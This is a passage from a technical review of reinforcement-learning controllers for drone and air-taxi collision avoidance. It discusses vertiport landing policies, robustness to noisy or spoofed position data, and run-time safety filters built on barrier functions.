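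Vlaskin, Groot and colleagues (2026), in *Centralized Landing Flow Merging for Drones Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, made such a comparison for a related task, in which a ground computer merges ten drones into a line for landing. The learned controller completed the task 25% faster than a geometric rule that each drone applied by itself, but was marginally less safe. It may have failed in some cases partly because it could act only every 50 s, while the rule could act every 10 s. Vlaskin and colleagues also tried a second learning algorithm, which settled into a holding pattern and never guided the drones in. The policy of Waltz and colleagues went through a similar stage early in training but got past it.

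### Long waits

The average time from entering the airspace to entering the landing zone rose from about 220 s with 5 aircraft to over 1,000 s with 30. Aircraft spent most of this time waiting for permission to land. After each 60 s landing, the next aircraft needed 30 to 45 s to reach the landing zone. One aircraft could therefore land every 90 to 105 s, while a new one arrived every 15 s.

At these rates, about 25 aircraft are in the airspace when the thirtieth enters. That is also the largest number used in training, so the test does not show what happens with more aircraft. The last aircraft would reach the landing zone about 45 minutes after the first entered the airspace, which could be a problem for battery-powered aircraft.

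Much of the wait comes from the landing rule. If the next aircraft received permission about 30 s earlier, it would reach the landing zone just as the zone became free, and the vertiport could handle roughly 50% more landings in dense traffic. The policy would then have to time the approach precisely, which is difficult when it cannot change the aircraft's speed.

### Position errors and clustered arrivals

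Waltz and colleagues repeated the simulations with random errors in every aircraft's position, although they had trained the policy on exact positions. The errors had a standard deviation of 10, 20 or 100 m in each direction, and they kept the entry check.

| Standard deviation | 95% of positions within | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 24 m | safety and efficiency remained high |
| 20 m | 49 m | safety and efficiency remained high |
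| 100 m | 245 m | more incidents, and some accidents |

The accidents at 100 m show that the entry check does not prevent accidents when the policy works from very poor data. Waltz and colleagues consider errors this large unrealistic, but they tested no errors between 20 and 100 m, and the urban GPS errors of up to 60 m cited earlier could fall in that range.

The errors were also easier to handle than real ones. They affected only positions, so speeds and headings stayed exact, although even a small heading error can hide a conflict, as the earlier table showed. They also changed independently every second, whereas reflected satellite signals cause errors that last longer.

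Waltz and colleagues credit the network's memory for the good results with position errors of 10 and 20 m, but they did not test a version without memory. Averaging three independent position errors would reduce their standard deviation by about 42%, so memory could help, but it covers only three seconds and would do little to reduce a lasting error. The wide spacing probably also helped, since a 20 m error matters little when the nearest aircraft is 300 m away.

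In another test, all aircraft arrived through the south gate in four clusters, two minutes apart. Each cluster had five aircraft on average, entering 10 s apart. Waltz and colleagues report that the aircraft quickly spread out and that the policy worked well unless an entry caused an immediate incident. They show two runs and give no statistics. At 10 m/s, an aircraft is 100 m from the gate when the next one enters, which already counts as an incident. The 300 m check would prevent this, but it would break up the cluster, because an aircraft at 13 m/s takes at least 23 s to get that far from the gate.

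### Flights with 27-gram drones

For the flight test, Waltz and colleagues used five Crazyflies, research quadcopters that weigh about 27 g and fly for up to 7 minutes. The airspace had a radius of 1.2 m, and the drones flew at about 0.15 m/s. Cameras around the room measured their positions. A notebook computer ran the policy for each drone and converted the chosen heading into a target position, which the drone's own controller followed.

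The researchers used the policy without retraining it, changing only the numbers that the inputs are divided by, so that 1.2 m in the room corresponded to 800 m in the simulation. The drones circled, kept their distance and, one after another, entered the landing zone, where a fixed program took over and landed them.

The test shows that the policy can steer real aircraft that do not follow commands perfectly, but it is much weaker evidence of safety. Five aircraft was the easiest level in the simulations, where no accidents occurred with fewer than 20. Waltz and colleagues present the flights in a video and do not report the number of flights or the smallest distance between drones. At this scale the 100 m limit shrinks to 15 cm and the 10 m limit to 1.5 cm, which is less than the width of a drone, so the simulated definition of an accident no longer makes sense.

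The cameras also provided much better positions than satellite navigation would, and there was no outdoor wind. One computer made all the decisions, so the test did not show whether aircraft could each make their own with delayed or missing messages.

### Altitude, hovering and priority

Later studies have changed the task, but those described here did not repeat the original experiment. In *Transformer-based Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Separation Assurance in Structured and Unstructured Airspaces* (2026), for example, simulated aircraft on two crossing routes can hover. This gives them another way to avoid a conflict, but they can also block one another indefinitely. The simulation therefore limits each aircraft to 20 minutes beyond its expected arrival time, based on battery capacity. The vertiport policy cannot cause this kind of deadlock because its aircraft never stop moving,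 but some of them would wait longer than 20 minutes.

*Real-time Priority-aware UAS Arrival Planning Framework for Multi-layer UTM* (Mohapatra, Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2026) uses several altitudes and no learning. The airspace is a funnel of rings that get lower towards the landing pad, and each ring has a fixed set of places where aircraft can hold. A central planner decides the landing order, then plans one aircraft at a time, choosing places, a path and times that do not conflict with the aircraft already planned. When wind delays an aircraft or a new one arrives, the planner updates the remaining plans. It can also let an aircraft with an emergency land early.

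Waltz and colleagues use a landing rule that gives no priority to emergencies, though they note that a first-come or lowest-battery rule could replace it. An advantage of their system is that the aircraft do not depend on a central planner, which could fail.

### Other policies and pilots

In the simulations, every aircraft used the same policy, so all of them circled in the same direction. If two companies trained the same network separately, their aircraft could circle in opposite directions. On a circle with a radius of 600 m, an aircraft flying at 13 m/s would then meet an oncoming aircraft about every 12 s if 12 were circling the other way. Waltz and colleagues did not test this case. Either direction works, so the simplest solution would be for the vertiport to prescribe one, but that would add another hand-written rule.

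*Separation Assurance between Heterogeneous Fleets of Small Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2026) examines mixed fleets in simulated drone traffic over Dallas. Companies with separately trained policies could share the airspace, but the outcome tended to favour one fleet, often the one with the stronger configuration. A learned policy interacted more safely with a rule-based fleet than with another learned policy. This suggests that a policy's safety record with copies of itself may not hold in traffic with other policies.

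Aircraft with human pilots are even harder to predict. *Reinforcement Learning for UAV Adaptive Conflict Detection and Resolution with VFR-dominated Aircraft* (2026) reports that a drone trained against crewed aircraft that behaved randomly avoided collisions consistently in simulation. Only one drone took avoiding action in that study, but at a busy vertiport, one aircraft flying straight through the ring could force many others to turn at once.

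### From drones to air taxis

Waltz and colleagues simulated a DJI Mavic Pro, a small camera drone, although they describe their system as a way to organise air taxis. A passenger aircraft would fly faster and need more room. At 40 m/s, a turn of 5° per second has a radius of 458 m, more than half the radius of the airspace.

The required separation would probably be larger too. *Resolving Conflicting Constraints in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Layered Safety* (2025) uses 1,500 ft (457 m) for simulated air taxis and cites proposals ranging from 500 to 2,200 ft. A ring with a radius of 700 m has room for 43 aircraft spaced 100 m apart, but only nine spaced 457 m apart. The vertiport would need much more airspace or far fewer waiting aircraft, and the policy would need new tests at those speeds and distances.

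The same study also flew a learned policy on three Crazyflie drones, which passed through two shared waypoints before landing. The system in *Reinforcement Learning-Based Air Traffic Deconfliction*, which flew on the Cessna Caravan, separates only two aircraft. Waltz and colleagues say the next step for their policy is to fly it on full-size vertical take-off aircraft.

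## How can a policy be trained to cope with noisy, missing or falsified observations?

The vertiport tests covered only random position errors. Data about other aircraft can also arrive late, fail to show that one is about to turn, or come from someone who wants to cause a collision. A method that solves one of these problems may not help with another.

| Problem | Example | What can help |
|---|---|---|
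| Random measurement error | each report is 30 m off in a new direction | memory, tracking, training with noise |
| Missing or late messages | the latest report is 5 s old | memory, tracking, an age for each report |
| Hidden intent | the intruder will turn at the next corner | broadcast routes, memory, a model of possible turns |
| Falsification | a transmitter feeds a drone false GPS signals | worst-case training, attack detection, a second kind of sensor |

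The two delivery drones at the crossing will pass 42 m apart. Random errors make some predictions of this distance too high and others too low, so averaging several reports helps. A message that is 5 s old places the intruder 100 m too far back and raises the predicted miss distance to 113 m, which hides the conflict. Averaging makes this error worse because earlier reports lag even further behind. If the age of the message is available to the controller, it can move the reported position forward by 20 m for each second of delay.

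Neither averaging nor a time stamp reveals that an aircraft is about to turn. They also don't expose a falsified position, which can look as smooth and precise as a true one. Many studies leave out these problems. For example, *Separation Assurance between Heterogeneous Fleets of Small Unmanned Aerial Systems*, the mixed-fleet study described earlier, assumes that aircraft share their states openly.

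### Memory

A policy that uses only the latest observation cannot average or fill gaps. A recurrent network can, because it carries a list of numbers, the hidden state z, from one step to the next and updates it with each new observation o:

z_t = F(z_{t−1}, o_t)

The policy then chooses its action from z_t, which serves as a learned substitute for the belief state. In LSTM networks, learned gates set how much old memory to keep and how much new data to add. When an observation is missing, the gates can leave the memory almost unchanged.

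If the gates keep 80% of the old position estimate and take 20% from each new report, the standard deviation of independent errors falls from 30 m to 10 m. But if reports arrive once a second, the estimate for an aircraft flying at 20 m/s trails 80 m behind it, so the network must also learn to move the estimate forward.

In *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides*, Conrad, Panda and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated drone with and without LSTM memory. The drone steers to a destination inside a 20 m square while other aircraft, the intruders, move around it. It receives the range and bearing of the nearest three, with position errors of about 5 cm. These readings refresh only every 0.2 to 0.6 s, are labelled with their age, and are blank in 15% of steps. Training began with three intruders and added more once the policy succeeded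 in 75% of flights. Without memory, the policy's success rate stalled at about 10% with three intruders. The LSTM policy passed 75% at every stage and progressed to ten intruders.

Poor traffic data cause only part of this large gap. The drone repeatedly received its destination for 0.5 s and then went 4 s without it, so a policy without memory usually had no information about where to go. The inputs also omitted intruder velocities, which a policy can only work out by comparing successive positions.

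Conrad and colleagues also checked what the memory contained by fitting linear formulas to estimate quantities from the hidden state. On a scale where 1 is perfect, estimates of the range to the nearest intruder scored 0.72 for the current range and 0.69 for the range 3 s in the future. The memory therefore held some information about how the encounter would develop.

Memory also makes a policy vulnerable to overrides. When a remote pilot or a backup system temporarily takes control, the hidden state accumulates the results of manoeuvres that the policy did not choose. To isolate this effect, Conrad and colleagues copied the memory from an interrupted flight into a matching uninterrupted flight, which raised the later collision rate by 4.6%. Erasing the memory after each override made performance worse, because it also removed useful information.

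The policy did better when it also received the action it had proposed and a flag showing whether that action had been overridden. With separate processing for these inputs, collisions caused by an override fell from 15% of paired flights to between 4% and 6%. The ordinary LSTM policy had also been trained with overrides, so that training alone was not enough. Designers who combine a policy with memory and a safety layer that can override it should probably include such a flag.

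Memory can help a camera-guided drone when something blocks its view. In *CMRL*, Hong, Liao and colleagues (2026) trained an LSTM to reconstruct both the current depth image and an earlier one, so that it retains information about free space that a large obstacle now hides. With the largest obstacles, their drone's success rate was 29 percentage points higher than that of the best competing method. Memory may account for only part of the gain, because they also changed how the network encodes each image. They tested the drone with obstacles such as trees and poles, not aircraft.

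### Estimating the state before the policy acts

A designer can put a tracker in front of the network so that the network doesn't have to learn this itself. The tracker predicts each aircraft's current position and takes a weighted average of the prediction and the new measurement. If the prediction has a standard deviation of 20 m and the measurement has one of 30 m, the best average gives the measurement a weight of 31% and has a standard deviation of 17 m. When no measurement arrives, the tracker keeps the prediction and increases its uncertainty.

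Engineers can test a tracker separately from the policy, which is much harder to do with the hidden state of an LSTM. But if the tracker passes on only its best estimate, the policy cannot distinguish a precise position from an uncertain one. ACAS X avoids this problem by using QMDP to average over its whole belief state.

A perception error can also make an avoidance controller useless, however good its policy is. In *Risk-Driven Design of Perception Systems* (2022), a vision system supplies a separate avoidance controller with its inputs, including a yes-or-no value for whether an intruder is present. If the vision system misses the intruder, the controller receives no input that would make it act.

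None of the studies of learned controllers described so far compares the same policy with and without a tracker, so it is unknown how much a tracker helps.

### Inferring what the intruder will do

When the data are correct but the intruder may turn, its intention is part of the hidden state, so the controller has to infer it from past movements and allow for several possibilities. *Pessimistic Iterative Planning for Robust POMDPs* (Galesloot, Suilen and colleagues, 2024) also considers the case where the probability of a turn is not known exactly. In its aircraft benchmark, the probabilities that govern the pilot's response and the intruder's changes of direction can lie anywhere between 0.6 and 0.8.

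Their method starts with one set of probabilities and trains a recurrent network to imitate a good policy for it. It then condenses the network's memory into at most nine states, so that the controller's performance can be calculated exactly instead of estimated from simulations. Next, it finds the probabilities within the permitted range that make this controller perform worst, retrains the network on them, and repeats the cycle.

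Over 20 training runs, the median worst-case cost was 103.30, compared with 116.03 for the best controller from an earlier method. A controller that knew the true state could not get below 94.24, so the new method removed more than half of the earlier controller's avoidable cost. It also did better than versions trained on fixed or randomly chosen probabilities. However, the cost is not a collision rate. The designer must also list every state and possible transition in advance, as for ACAS X.

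### Training with random errors

The simplest way to prepare a policy for noise is to add random errors to its observations during training and compute the reward from the true positions. Suppose the observed miss distance is 105 m, with a standard deviation of 20 m, and the required separation is 100 m. If all true distances are equally likely beforehand, the true distance is below 100 m about 40% of the time. A policy trained on exact data learns that 105 m is safe, whereas one trained with noise often receives a penalty when it observes 105 m and learns to leave more room.

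The policy thus learns a safety margin that a designer would otherwise have to set by hand. The margin is too small if real errors are larger than those used in training, and it makes the aircraft manoeuvre more than necessary if they are smaller.

Brittain and colleagues tested their air-taxi controllers with random ADS-B errors of roughly 10 m horizontally and 100 ft vertically (one standard deviation). The vertical error is as large as the vertical limit for an NMAC. Even with this noise, their newer controller had a lower risk ratio than the older one with perfect data. Because this compares two learning algorithms, it doesn't show what training with noise adds. The vertiport policy also tolerated random errors of 20 m, although it was trained on exact positions. Small independent errors may therefore need no special training where aircraft keep well apart.

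In another test, some of the 100 aircraft received no data about intruders for the whole flight. Neither memory nor a tracker can make up for data that never arrives, so the other aircraft have to do all the avoiding. The risk ratio rose with the number of aircraft without data, but it rose much less for the newer controller. Occasional lost messages, which are probably more common, would be a milder test.

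*Safety Enhancement for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Autonomous Separation Assurance* (Guo, Brittain and Wei, 2021) describes two safety modules. One disturbs the policy's inputs during flight instead of during training, so that the choice of action depends less on one exact observation. The other randomly switches off parts of the network to estimate how uncertain the policy itself is. Both modules improved safety in the paper's simulations.

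### Training against a worst-case picture

Because random errors are rarely the most harmful ones possible, Zongo and colleagues train their speed-control policy against errors chosen by an imaginary adversary. Each second, the policy receives a false traffic picture with probability R and the true one otherwise. In the false picture, every position can be wrong by up to 60 m in each horizontal direction, every speed by up to 2 m/s and every heading by up to 5°. These errors can affect the ownship and up to five intruders at once, so the relative position of two aircraft can be wrong by up to 170 m.

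The adversary searches within the error limits for the false traffic picture S with the lowest value V(S). The value function V gives the total future reward expected from S under the policy. During training, a second output of the network, called the critic, estimates this value.

Searching through all permitted pictures would be slow, so Zongo and colleagues approximate V by a straight line around the true picture. Let gᵢ be the gradient of V for input i, meaning how much V changes when that input increases by one unit, and let δᵢ be the error in that input. Then

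V(S + δ) ≈ V(S) + g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + …

Each error appears in only one term, so the adversary can choose each separately. If gᵢ is positive, the lowest value comes from the largest permitted negative error, −κᵢ. If gᵢ is negative, it comes from +κᵢ. The false picture is therefore

Ξ = S − κ × sign(g)

where the formula applies to each input separately. The value falls by κ₁|g₁| + κ₂|g₂| + ….

For instance, suppose V rises by 0.004 for each metre an intruder is further east, and falls by 0.001 for each metre it is further north and by 0.02 for each extra m/s of speed. The adversary then reports the intruder 60 m too far west, 60 m too far north and 2 m/s too fast, which lowers V by 0.24 + 0.06 + 0.04 = 0.34. The adversary finds these errors with one gradient calculation, instead of a search that would need many steps for every training example.

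Zongo and colleagues prove that the formula's error is at most ½L|κ|², where L measures how quickly the gradient changes. The formula is very accurate when observation errors are small, but doubling the permitted observation error quadruples the bound, and 60 m is not small when the required separation is 100 m.

The formula can overshoot the worst-looking observation, as the two delivery drones show. The ownship leads by 60 m at the crossing, and the value falls as this lead shrinks. The formula moves the ownship back 60 m along its route and the intruder forward 60 m along its own. The intruder then appears to lead by 60 m, so the predicted miss distance is still 42 m. Shifts half as large would have shown a direct collision, which looks worst. The false observation is still harmful, because an ownship that appears to be second would brake, and one step of braking cuts the real miss distance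 to 10 m.

A more serious limitation is that this adversary looks for false observations that make the situation seem dangerous. A real attacker might prefer to make it seem safe, as in the earlier example, where errors of 60 m raised the predicted miss distance to 127 m and hid the conflict. Such observations have a high value, so the training objective does not lead the adversary to choose them.

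### The two regularisers and the performance bound

Zongo and colleagues first train an ordinary policy on true observations, then freeze it as a teacher. They train a second policy on a mixture of true and false observations, with R between 0 and 0.5. The frozen critic generates the false observations, so the adversary does not change while the second policy learns.

This second phase uses two extra penalties, called regularisers. Both use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much two sets of probabilities differ and is zero when they are the same.

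- The *invariance* penalty compares the policy's action probabilities for the true picture with those for the false one. It pushes the policy to act the same way in both cases.
- The *anchor* penalty compares the new policy with the teacher on true pictures, which discourages it from losing skills that it already had.

Suppose the policy holds speed, speeds up or slows down with probabilities of 70%, 20% and 10% given the true observation, and 50%, 30% and 20% given the false one. The KL divergence is 0.085.

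The invariance penalty also leads to a bound on the harm that false pictures can do. If the action probabilities barely change, the average value of the chosen action cannot change much either. Let B be the average KL divergence between the two sets of probabilities, and Q_max the largest absolute value of any action. One decision based on a false picture then costs at most Q_max√(2B) on average. Adding up all future decisions, discounted by γ, gives

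expected loss ≤ R × γ/(1 − γ) × Q_max × √(2B)

The bound grows in proportion to R, so performance cannot collapse suddenly at some critical rate of corruption as long as B stays small. The guarantee is very weak, however. With γ = 0.99, R = 0.35 and the example's divergence of 0.085, it allows a loss of 14 times Q_max, although the largest possible loss is only about twice Q_max. To guarantee a loss below a tenth of Q_max, B would have to be below about 0.000004. Zongo and colleagues do not report the B their policy reached. The bound also applies to the reward, not to the number of NMACs.

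### Results over 100 episodes per setting

The test airspace has two routes, each about 10 km long, that cross once and later merge. Drones enter each route at least 30 s apart and cruise at 20 m/s. The table gives the average number of NMACs per simulated episode, counting every pass within 100 m.

| Share of false pictures, R | Ordinary policy | Robust policy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to about 0.25 | near zero | near zero |
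| about 0.35 | rising steeply | near zero |
| 0.95 | about 18 | about 5 |

The robust policy performed about as well as the ordinary one on true data, so the extra training did not visibly reduce safety. The share of falsified observations it could tolerate rose only from about a quarter to about a third. The difference was much larger under heavy corruption, where the robust policy had about 70% fewer NMACs, although its remaining five per episode would still be unacceptable in service. It also kept larger minimum distances between aircraft at every level of corruption.

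Zongo and colleagues then removed each regulariser in turn. With the invariance penalty alone, NMACs were frequent even when every observation was true, probably because a policy can most easily act the same on true and false observations by ignoring the traffic. With the anchor alone, the policy did well at low corruption but deteriorated sharply above R = 0.5. The full method, with both regularisers, did best.

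### How far the test is from real spoofing

The simulation falsifies each second's observation independently with probability R. At R = 0.35, ten false observations in a row would occur about once in 36,000 sequences of ten, so the policy soon receives a true observation and can reverse a wrong speed change. In a real attack, the spoofer first matches the authentic satellite signal, takes over the receiver and then slowly moves the reported position away from the true one. Zongo and colleagues expect their method's advantage to shrink as attacks become more persistent.

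The paper cites field tests in which 5–40% of spoofing attempts succeeded. These figures measure how often attacks succeed, not how often an aircraft's reported position is wrong, so they aren't comparable to the range that the robust policy can handle, even though the numbers seem to match. Once an attack succeeds, the victim's position can be wrong in every second until the attack ends, which is closer to R = 1 for that aircraft.

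The independent errors would also be fairly easy to detect. A drone with a top speed of 36 m/s cannot jump 60 m sideways and be back on its route a second later, so a tracker could reject many of the false observations. The study compares the robust policy only with the ordinary one, so it doesn't show whether worst-case training works better than a tracker, random noise in training or another robust method. The simulation also leaves out lost and delayed messages, which would affect real Remote ID broadcasts at the same time as these errors.

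### Attacks that drift

A smooth attack is easy to describe mathematically. Panda and Guo (2025), in *Real-Time Bayesian Detection of Drift-Evasive GNSS Spoofing*, use

reported position = (1 − α) × true position + α × attacker's target

where α rises steadily from 0 to 1. If the target is always 100 m to one side of the true position and α takes 50 s to reach 1, the report drifts by only 2 m/s, which could pass for an ordinary velocity error.

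Their defence monitors the critic's value estimates, which change when the observations no longer fit normal flight. At each step, an algorithm calculates how long ago the pattern of these estimates most probably changed, and a recent change triggers an alarm. The method detected such attacks more accurately than conventional spoofing detectors. An alarm does not supply the true position, so the drone still needs another sensor or a way to correct its observations. Zongo and Wei later tried to correct the observations with a run-time filter.

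*Curriculum-Adapted Robust Reinforcement Learning for UAV Deconfliction in Adversarial Environments* (Panda, Perrusquía and Guo, 2025) tests whether a policy can learn to withstand an attack absent from its training. The policy is trained on one kind of false observation and evaluated on another. As in the work of Zongo and colleagues, the observation errors used in training come from a gradient, but the algorithm takes several small steps and recalculates the gradient after each. The permitted error grows in 13 stages.

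At each stage, the method compares the critic's prediction errors with those from the previous stage. A prediction error is the difference between the value the critic gave a situation and the value suggested by what happened next. The method sorts both sets by size, averages the differences between errors of the same rank, and adjusts the critic to keep this average small. For example, errors of 0, 1 and 2 compared with 1, 2 and 6 give an average difference of 2. This is meant to help the critic adapt to stronger attacks without losing what it has already learned.

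In the first test, a spoofer shifted the drone's reported position by a constant amount. The curriculum-trained policy reached its destination within 500 steps in 99–100% of flights, compared with 20–24% for the best of the other robust methods. A policy with no robust training did better than several of those methods. Training against the wrong kind of error can therefore be worse than no robust training. This is a reason to doubt that Zongo and colleagues' results would carry over to a drifting attack.

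The success rate of 99–100% is weak evidence of collision avoidance, because Panda and colleagues count a flight as successful if it reaches the destination in time, whether or not it stayed clear of traffic. The rate is also puzzling, because a constant offset makes the destination appear in the wrong place too, and none of the policy's inputs reveals the offset. The drone could hardly arrive so reliably unless the offset was small or some other part of the simulation used the true position.

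The second test is closer to a real threat. As the drone approaches an obstacle, the spoofer gradually shifts its reported position away from that obstacle, by up to 8 m, so the drone seems to have more room than it does. The adversary of Zongo and colleagues has no reason to choose this kind of deception. Most flights still reached their destination under every method. The curriculum-trained policy needed up to 22% fewer steps than the best competing robust method, and it had the smallest gap between apparent and true clearance. Panda and colleagues used deconfliction tests to choose which training stage to use, which would favour their policy if the final comparison used the same tests.

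The theory guarantees that an unfamiliar attack will reduce reward by only a limited amount if the critic's prediction errors stay close to those of the last training stage. Nobody can check this condition before the attack happens.

A single policy may not suit every attack. Panda and Guo (2025), in *Robust Policy Switching for Antifragile Reinforcement Learning for UAV Deconfliction*, train several policies, each with an adversary that controls a different share of every action. During flight, an algorithm tries the policies, records how well each one limits the disturbance to the critic's estimates, and gives recent results more weight. Under gradient-based and spoofing attacks, switching produced shorter paths and more conflict-free flights than single robust policies. But the algorithm needs time to identify which policy works, and a drone 15 s from a collision has time for only a few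 wrong choices.

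## Can a filter added at run time make a learned policy safer?

Nobody can list in advance every error that a policy will encounter in service, and retraining for each new one is slow. A run-time filter works alongside the trained policy during flight without changing it. An *action filter* checks each action the policy chooses and replaces it if it is unsafe. An *observation filter* alters the data the policy receives so that traffic appears closer or faster than reported, but the policy still chooses the action.

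Some fighter aircraft already use action filters. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes a 2016 flight over Arizona in which an F-16 student pilot passed out during a turn at nearly 9 g. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 ft to below 8,000 ft in less than 10 seconds. Its automatic ground-collision avoidance system then rolled the wings level and pulled up. A filter can check a neural network's commands in the same way as a pilot's.

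### What a barrier function measures

An aircraft can be far enough from its neighbour now and still be unable to avoid it. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a wingman who must stay 30 m from the lead aircraft. At just over 30 m the wingman still meets this limit, but may be approaching too fast to turn away. An action filter therefore has to keep the aircraft within a smaller *safe set*, the states from which the aircraft can still avoid every later breach of the limit.

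A *control barrier function* h describes the safe set with one number, which is positive inside the set, zero at its edge and negative outside. For a controller that acts at fixed intervals, the condition is

h(next state) ≥ (1 − γ) × h(current state)

where γ is between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.2, h may lose at most a fifth of its value per step, so it can approach zero but never cross it. Some available action must always satisfy the condition, as the definition in *Safe Navigation in Uncertain Crowded Environments Using Risk Adaptive CVaR Barrier Functions* (2025) requires. The filter then picks the permitted action closest to the one the policy wanted.

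For drones that must stay D = 100 m apart, Zongo and Wei use

h = |r|² − D² + α(r·v)

where r and v are again the relative position and velocity. The constant α, in seconds, sets how much an approach lowers h.

### One step with numbers

Take the two delivery drones again, each flying at 20 m/s towards the crossing. Three seconds into the encounter, the ownship is 240 m from the crossing and the intruder 300 m. With α = 5 s,

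h = 300² + 240² − 100² − 5 × 20 × (300 + 240) = 83,600

With γ = 0.2, h must be at least 66,880 one second later. The ownship can change its speed by 2.57 m/s.

| Action | h after 1 s | Permitted? | Predicted miss distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow down | 70,540 | yes | 16 m |
| Hold speed | 66,800 | no | 42 m |
| Speed up | 63,139 | no | 65 m |

The filter permits only braking, which reduces the closing speed at once but gives up the ownship's lead at the crossing. If the policy keeps proposing to hold speed and the intruder does not react, the filter brakes every second until the ownship reaches its minimum speed of 7.5 m/s. From then on no action satisfies the condition, and the drones pass 97 m apart. That is much better than 42 m, but four steps of acceleration would have given 110 m. This h is not a control barrier function in the strict sense, because a permitted action does not always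 exist.

### The same estimate in two filters

Zongo and Wei compared both kinds of filter on one policy they had trained only on accurate data. The simulated traffic followed the set-up of the adversarial-training study described earlier, with about 65 drones per episode. Reported positions could be wrong by up to R × 60 m along each axis and speeds by up to R × 2 m/s, but headings were correct. R here sets the size of an error that is always present, whereas in the earlier study it was the probability of a false picture in any given second. The errors were chosen to hide danger by making aircraft appear farther apart and slower to close than they were.

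The two filters start with the same calculation. The designer assumes a level of degradation, R_max, and the filter finds the state with the lowest h that is consistent with the reported data. It does this by shifting the reported positions of the two aircraft towards each other by R_max × 60 m along each axis and adjusting their speeds so that they close faster. With R_max = 0.7, each position shifts by 42 m along each axis, so the gap along each axis shrinks by 84 m.

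The action filter lets the policy choose an action using the uncorrected data, then tests that action on the worst-case state. The observation filter gives the policy the worst-case state and carries out the action the policy selects. Both filters take very little computation.

At every R_max tested, the number of NMACs (here, passes within 100 m) with action filtering was statistically indistinguishable from the number without it. Up to R_max = 0.7, the filter changed relatively few actions. At R_max = 1, it overrode every action when the data were nearly accurate, but this did not help either.

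Observation filtering with R_max = 0.7 worked much better:

| Degradation R | NMACs per episode, no filter | NMACs per episode, observation filter |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.02 |
| 0.35 | 0.19 | 0.01 |
| 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.01 |
| 0.75 | 0.23 | 0.01 |
| 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.08 |
| Reported mean | 0.24 | 0.02 |

The reported means fell by about 90% and apparently cover all 21 levels of R that Zongo and Wei tested. Across the six levels in the table, the average fell from 0.27 to 0.035. The average minimum separation rose from 250 m to 375 m.

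Each rate comes from 100 episodes, so 0.01 means a single NMAC. The true rate could easily be several times higher, and there are too few episodes to rank the filtered results at R = 0.25, 0.35, 0.50 and 0.75. The filter's overall benefit is still clear, because the differences of 19 NMACs against 1 and 67 against 8 are far too large to be chance. The increase with accurate data (8 NMACs against 2) is less certain, since chance alone would produce a difference this large about one time in ten. But the filter could plausibly cause it, because at R = 0 it moves every aircraft away from its correct position.

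The choice of R_max matters because the true level of degradation is unknown in flight. At R_max = 0.1, the observation filter gave little protection once R reached 0.25. At R_max = 1, there were more NMACs with the filter than without it when the data were accurate. Zongo and Wei suggest setting R_max to 0.7 to 1 between tall buildings and 0.4 to 0.5 in suburbs. They expect the filter to cause earlier and more frequent braking, but did not measure the resulting delay.

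### Why did only one filter help?

Zongo and Wei argue that the barrier condition covers only the next second, while the policy has learned sequences of speed changes that resolve an encounter over many seconds. An action filter interrupts these sequences, whereas an observation filter leaves them intact and gives the policy more cautious data.

The crossing example fits this explanation, since the one-step rule brakes when the better plan is to accelerate. The effect of α fits it too. As α rose from 1 to 20 s, the action filter intervened in more encounters that the policy would have resolved by itself, and its results got worse. Changing α made almost no difference to the observation filter. The action filter had about as many NMACs as the unfiltered policy at α = 10 s and fewer at 1 s, so a better-tuned barrier might have helped a little.

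But the experiment did not show that the one-step rule was the cause. The barrier was designed by hand, the policy had never trained with it, and the filter could choose among only three speed changes. A fairer test of action filtering would use a barrier that predicts further ahead, or allow turns.

The test may also have favoured the observation filter. The simulated errors make aircraft appear farther apart, which the filter corrects by moving the observed positions closer together. If the errors and the corrections act along the same axes, a filter set to 0.7 almost exactly restores the true positions when R is 0.7. That would explain why its results are worst at R = 0, where it moves each aircraft's observed position 42 m too far, and at R = 1, where its correction falls 18 m short. The action filter leaves the policy choosing from false data and uses the worst-case estimate only to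 veto some of its choices.

Other errors would not cancel as completely. The earlier errors of 60 m along the drones' routes hid the conflict by raising the predicted miss distance to 127 m. At R_max = 0.7, the observation filter shortens the gap by 84 m along both routes, which reduces the time to closest approach from 16.5 s to 11.5 s but leaves the predicted miss distance at 127 m. The policy might still react to the shorter distance, but the filter does not expose the conflict, because its estimate is the worst case for h rather than for d_CPA, and h depends on distance and closing rate.

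The filter also needs correct headings. Zongo and Wei acknowledge that an attacker who could falsify headings might defeat the filter by making a head-on encounter look like a crossing. They have not tested the filter on an adversarially trained policy, though they expect the two methods to complement each other.

### What an action filter can guarantee

An observation filter cannot guarantee safety by itself, because the outcome depends on how the policy responds to the changed data. An action filter can, in principle, keep the aircraft in the safe set whatever the policy proposes. Engineers have to verify the filter, but it is usually much simpler than the policy, and they need not verify it again each time the network is retrained. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) calls this approach the most likely near-term route to certifying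 advanced controllers, until engineers can prove the properties of neural networks directly. The standard ASTM F3269-21 gives recommendations for systems that use this approach.

The guarantee holds only if the filter has correct bounds on the aircraft's state, an accurate model of how it moves, and a permitted action at every step. Zongo and Wei's filter meets the first condition when R_max is high enough, but in the crossing example at least one step has no permitted action. Their better results with observation filtering therefore show that a badly matched barrier can add little, not that action filters should be dismissed.

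### Barriers built from an escape manoeuvre

A filter can ensure that a safe action exists by preparing an escape manoeuvre and repeatedly checking that it would still work. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter called Guardrails that simulates a backup manoeuvre, such as a return to level flight, from the current state. It uses the smallest safety margin along the simulated path as h. As h approaches zero, Guardrails mixes more of the backup manoeuvre into the pilot's commands, so control passes smoothly to the backup.

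Singletary and colleagues tested a run-time filter based on barrier functions on a modified F-16, in 14 scenarios over five flights. The filter kept the aircraft within limits on g-force, altitude and flight area, even when the pilot deliberately tried to break them. The tests involved no other traffic and no learned policy. They show that such a filter can work on a full-size aircraft, but do not measure how well it prevents collisions.

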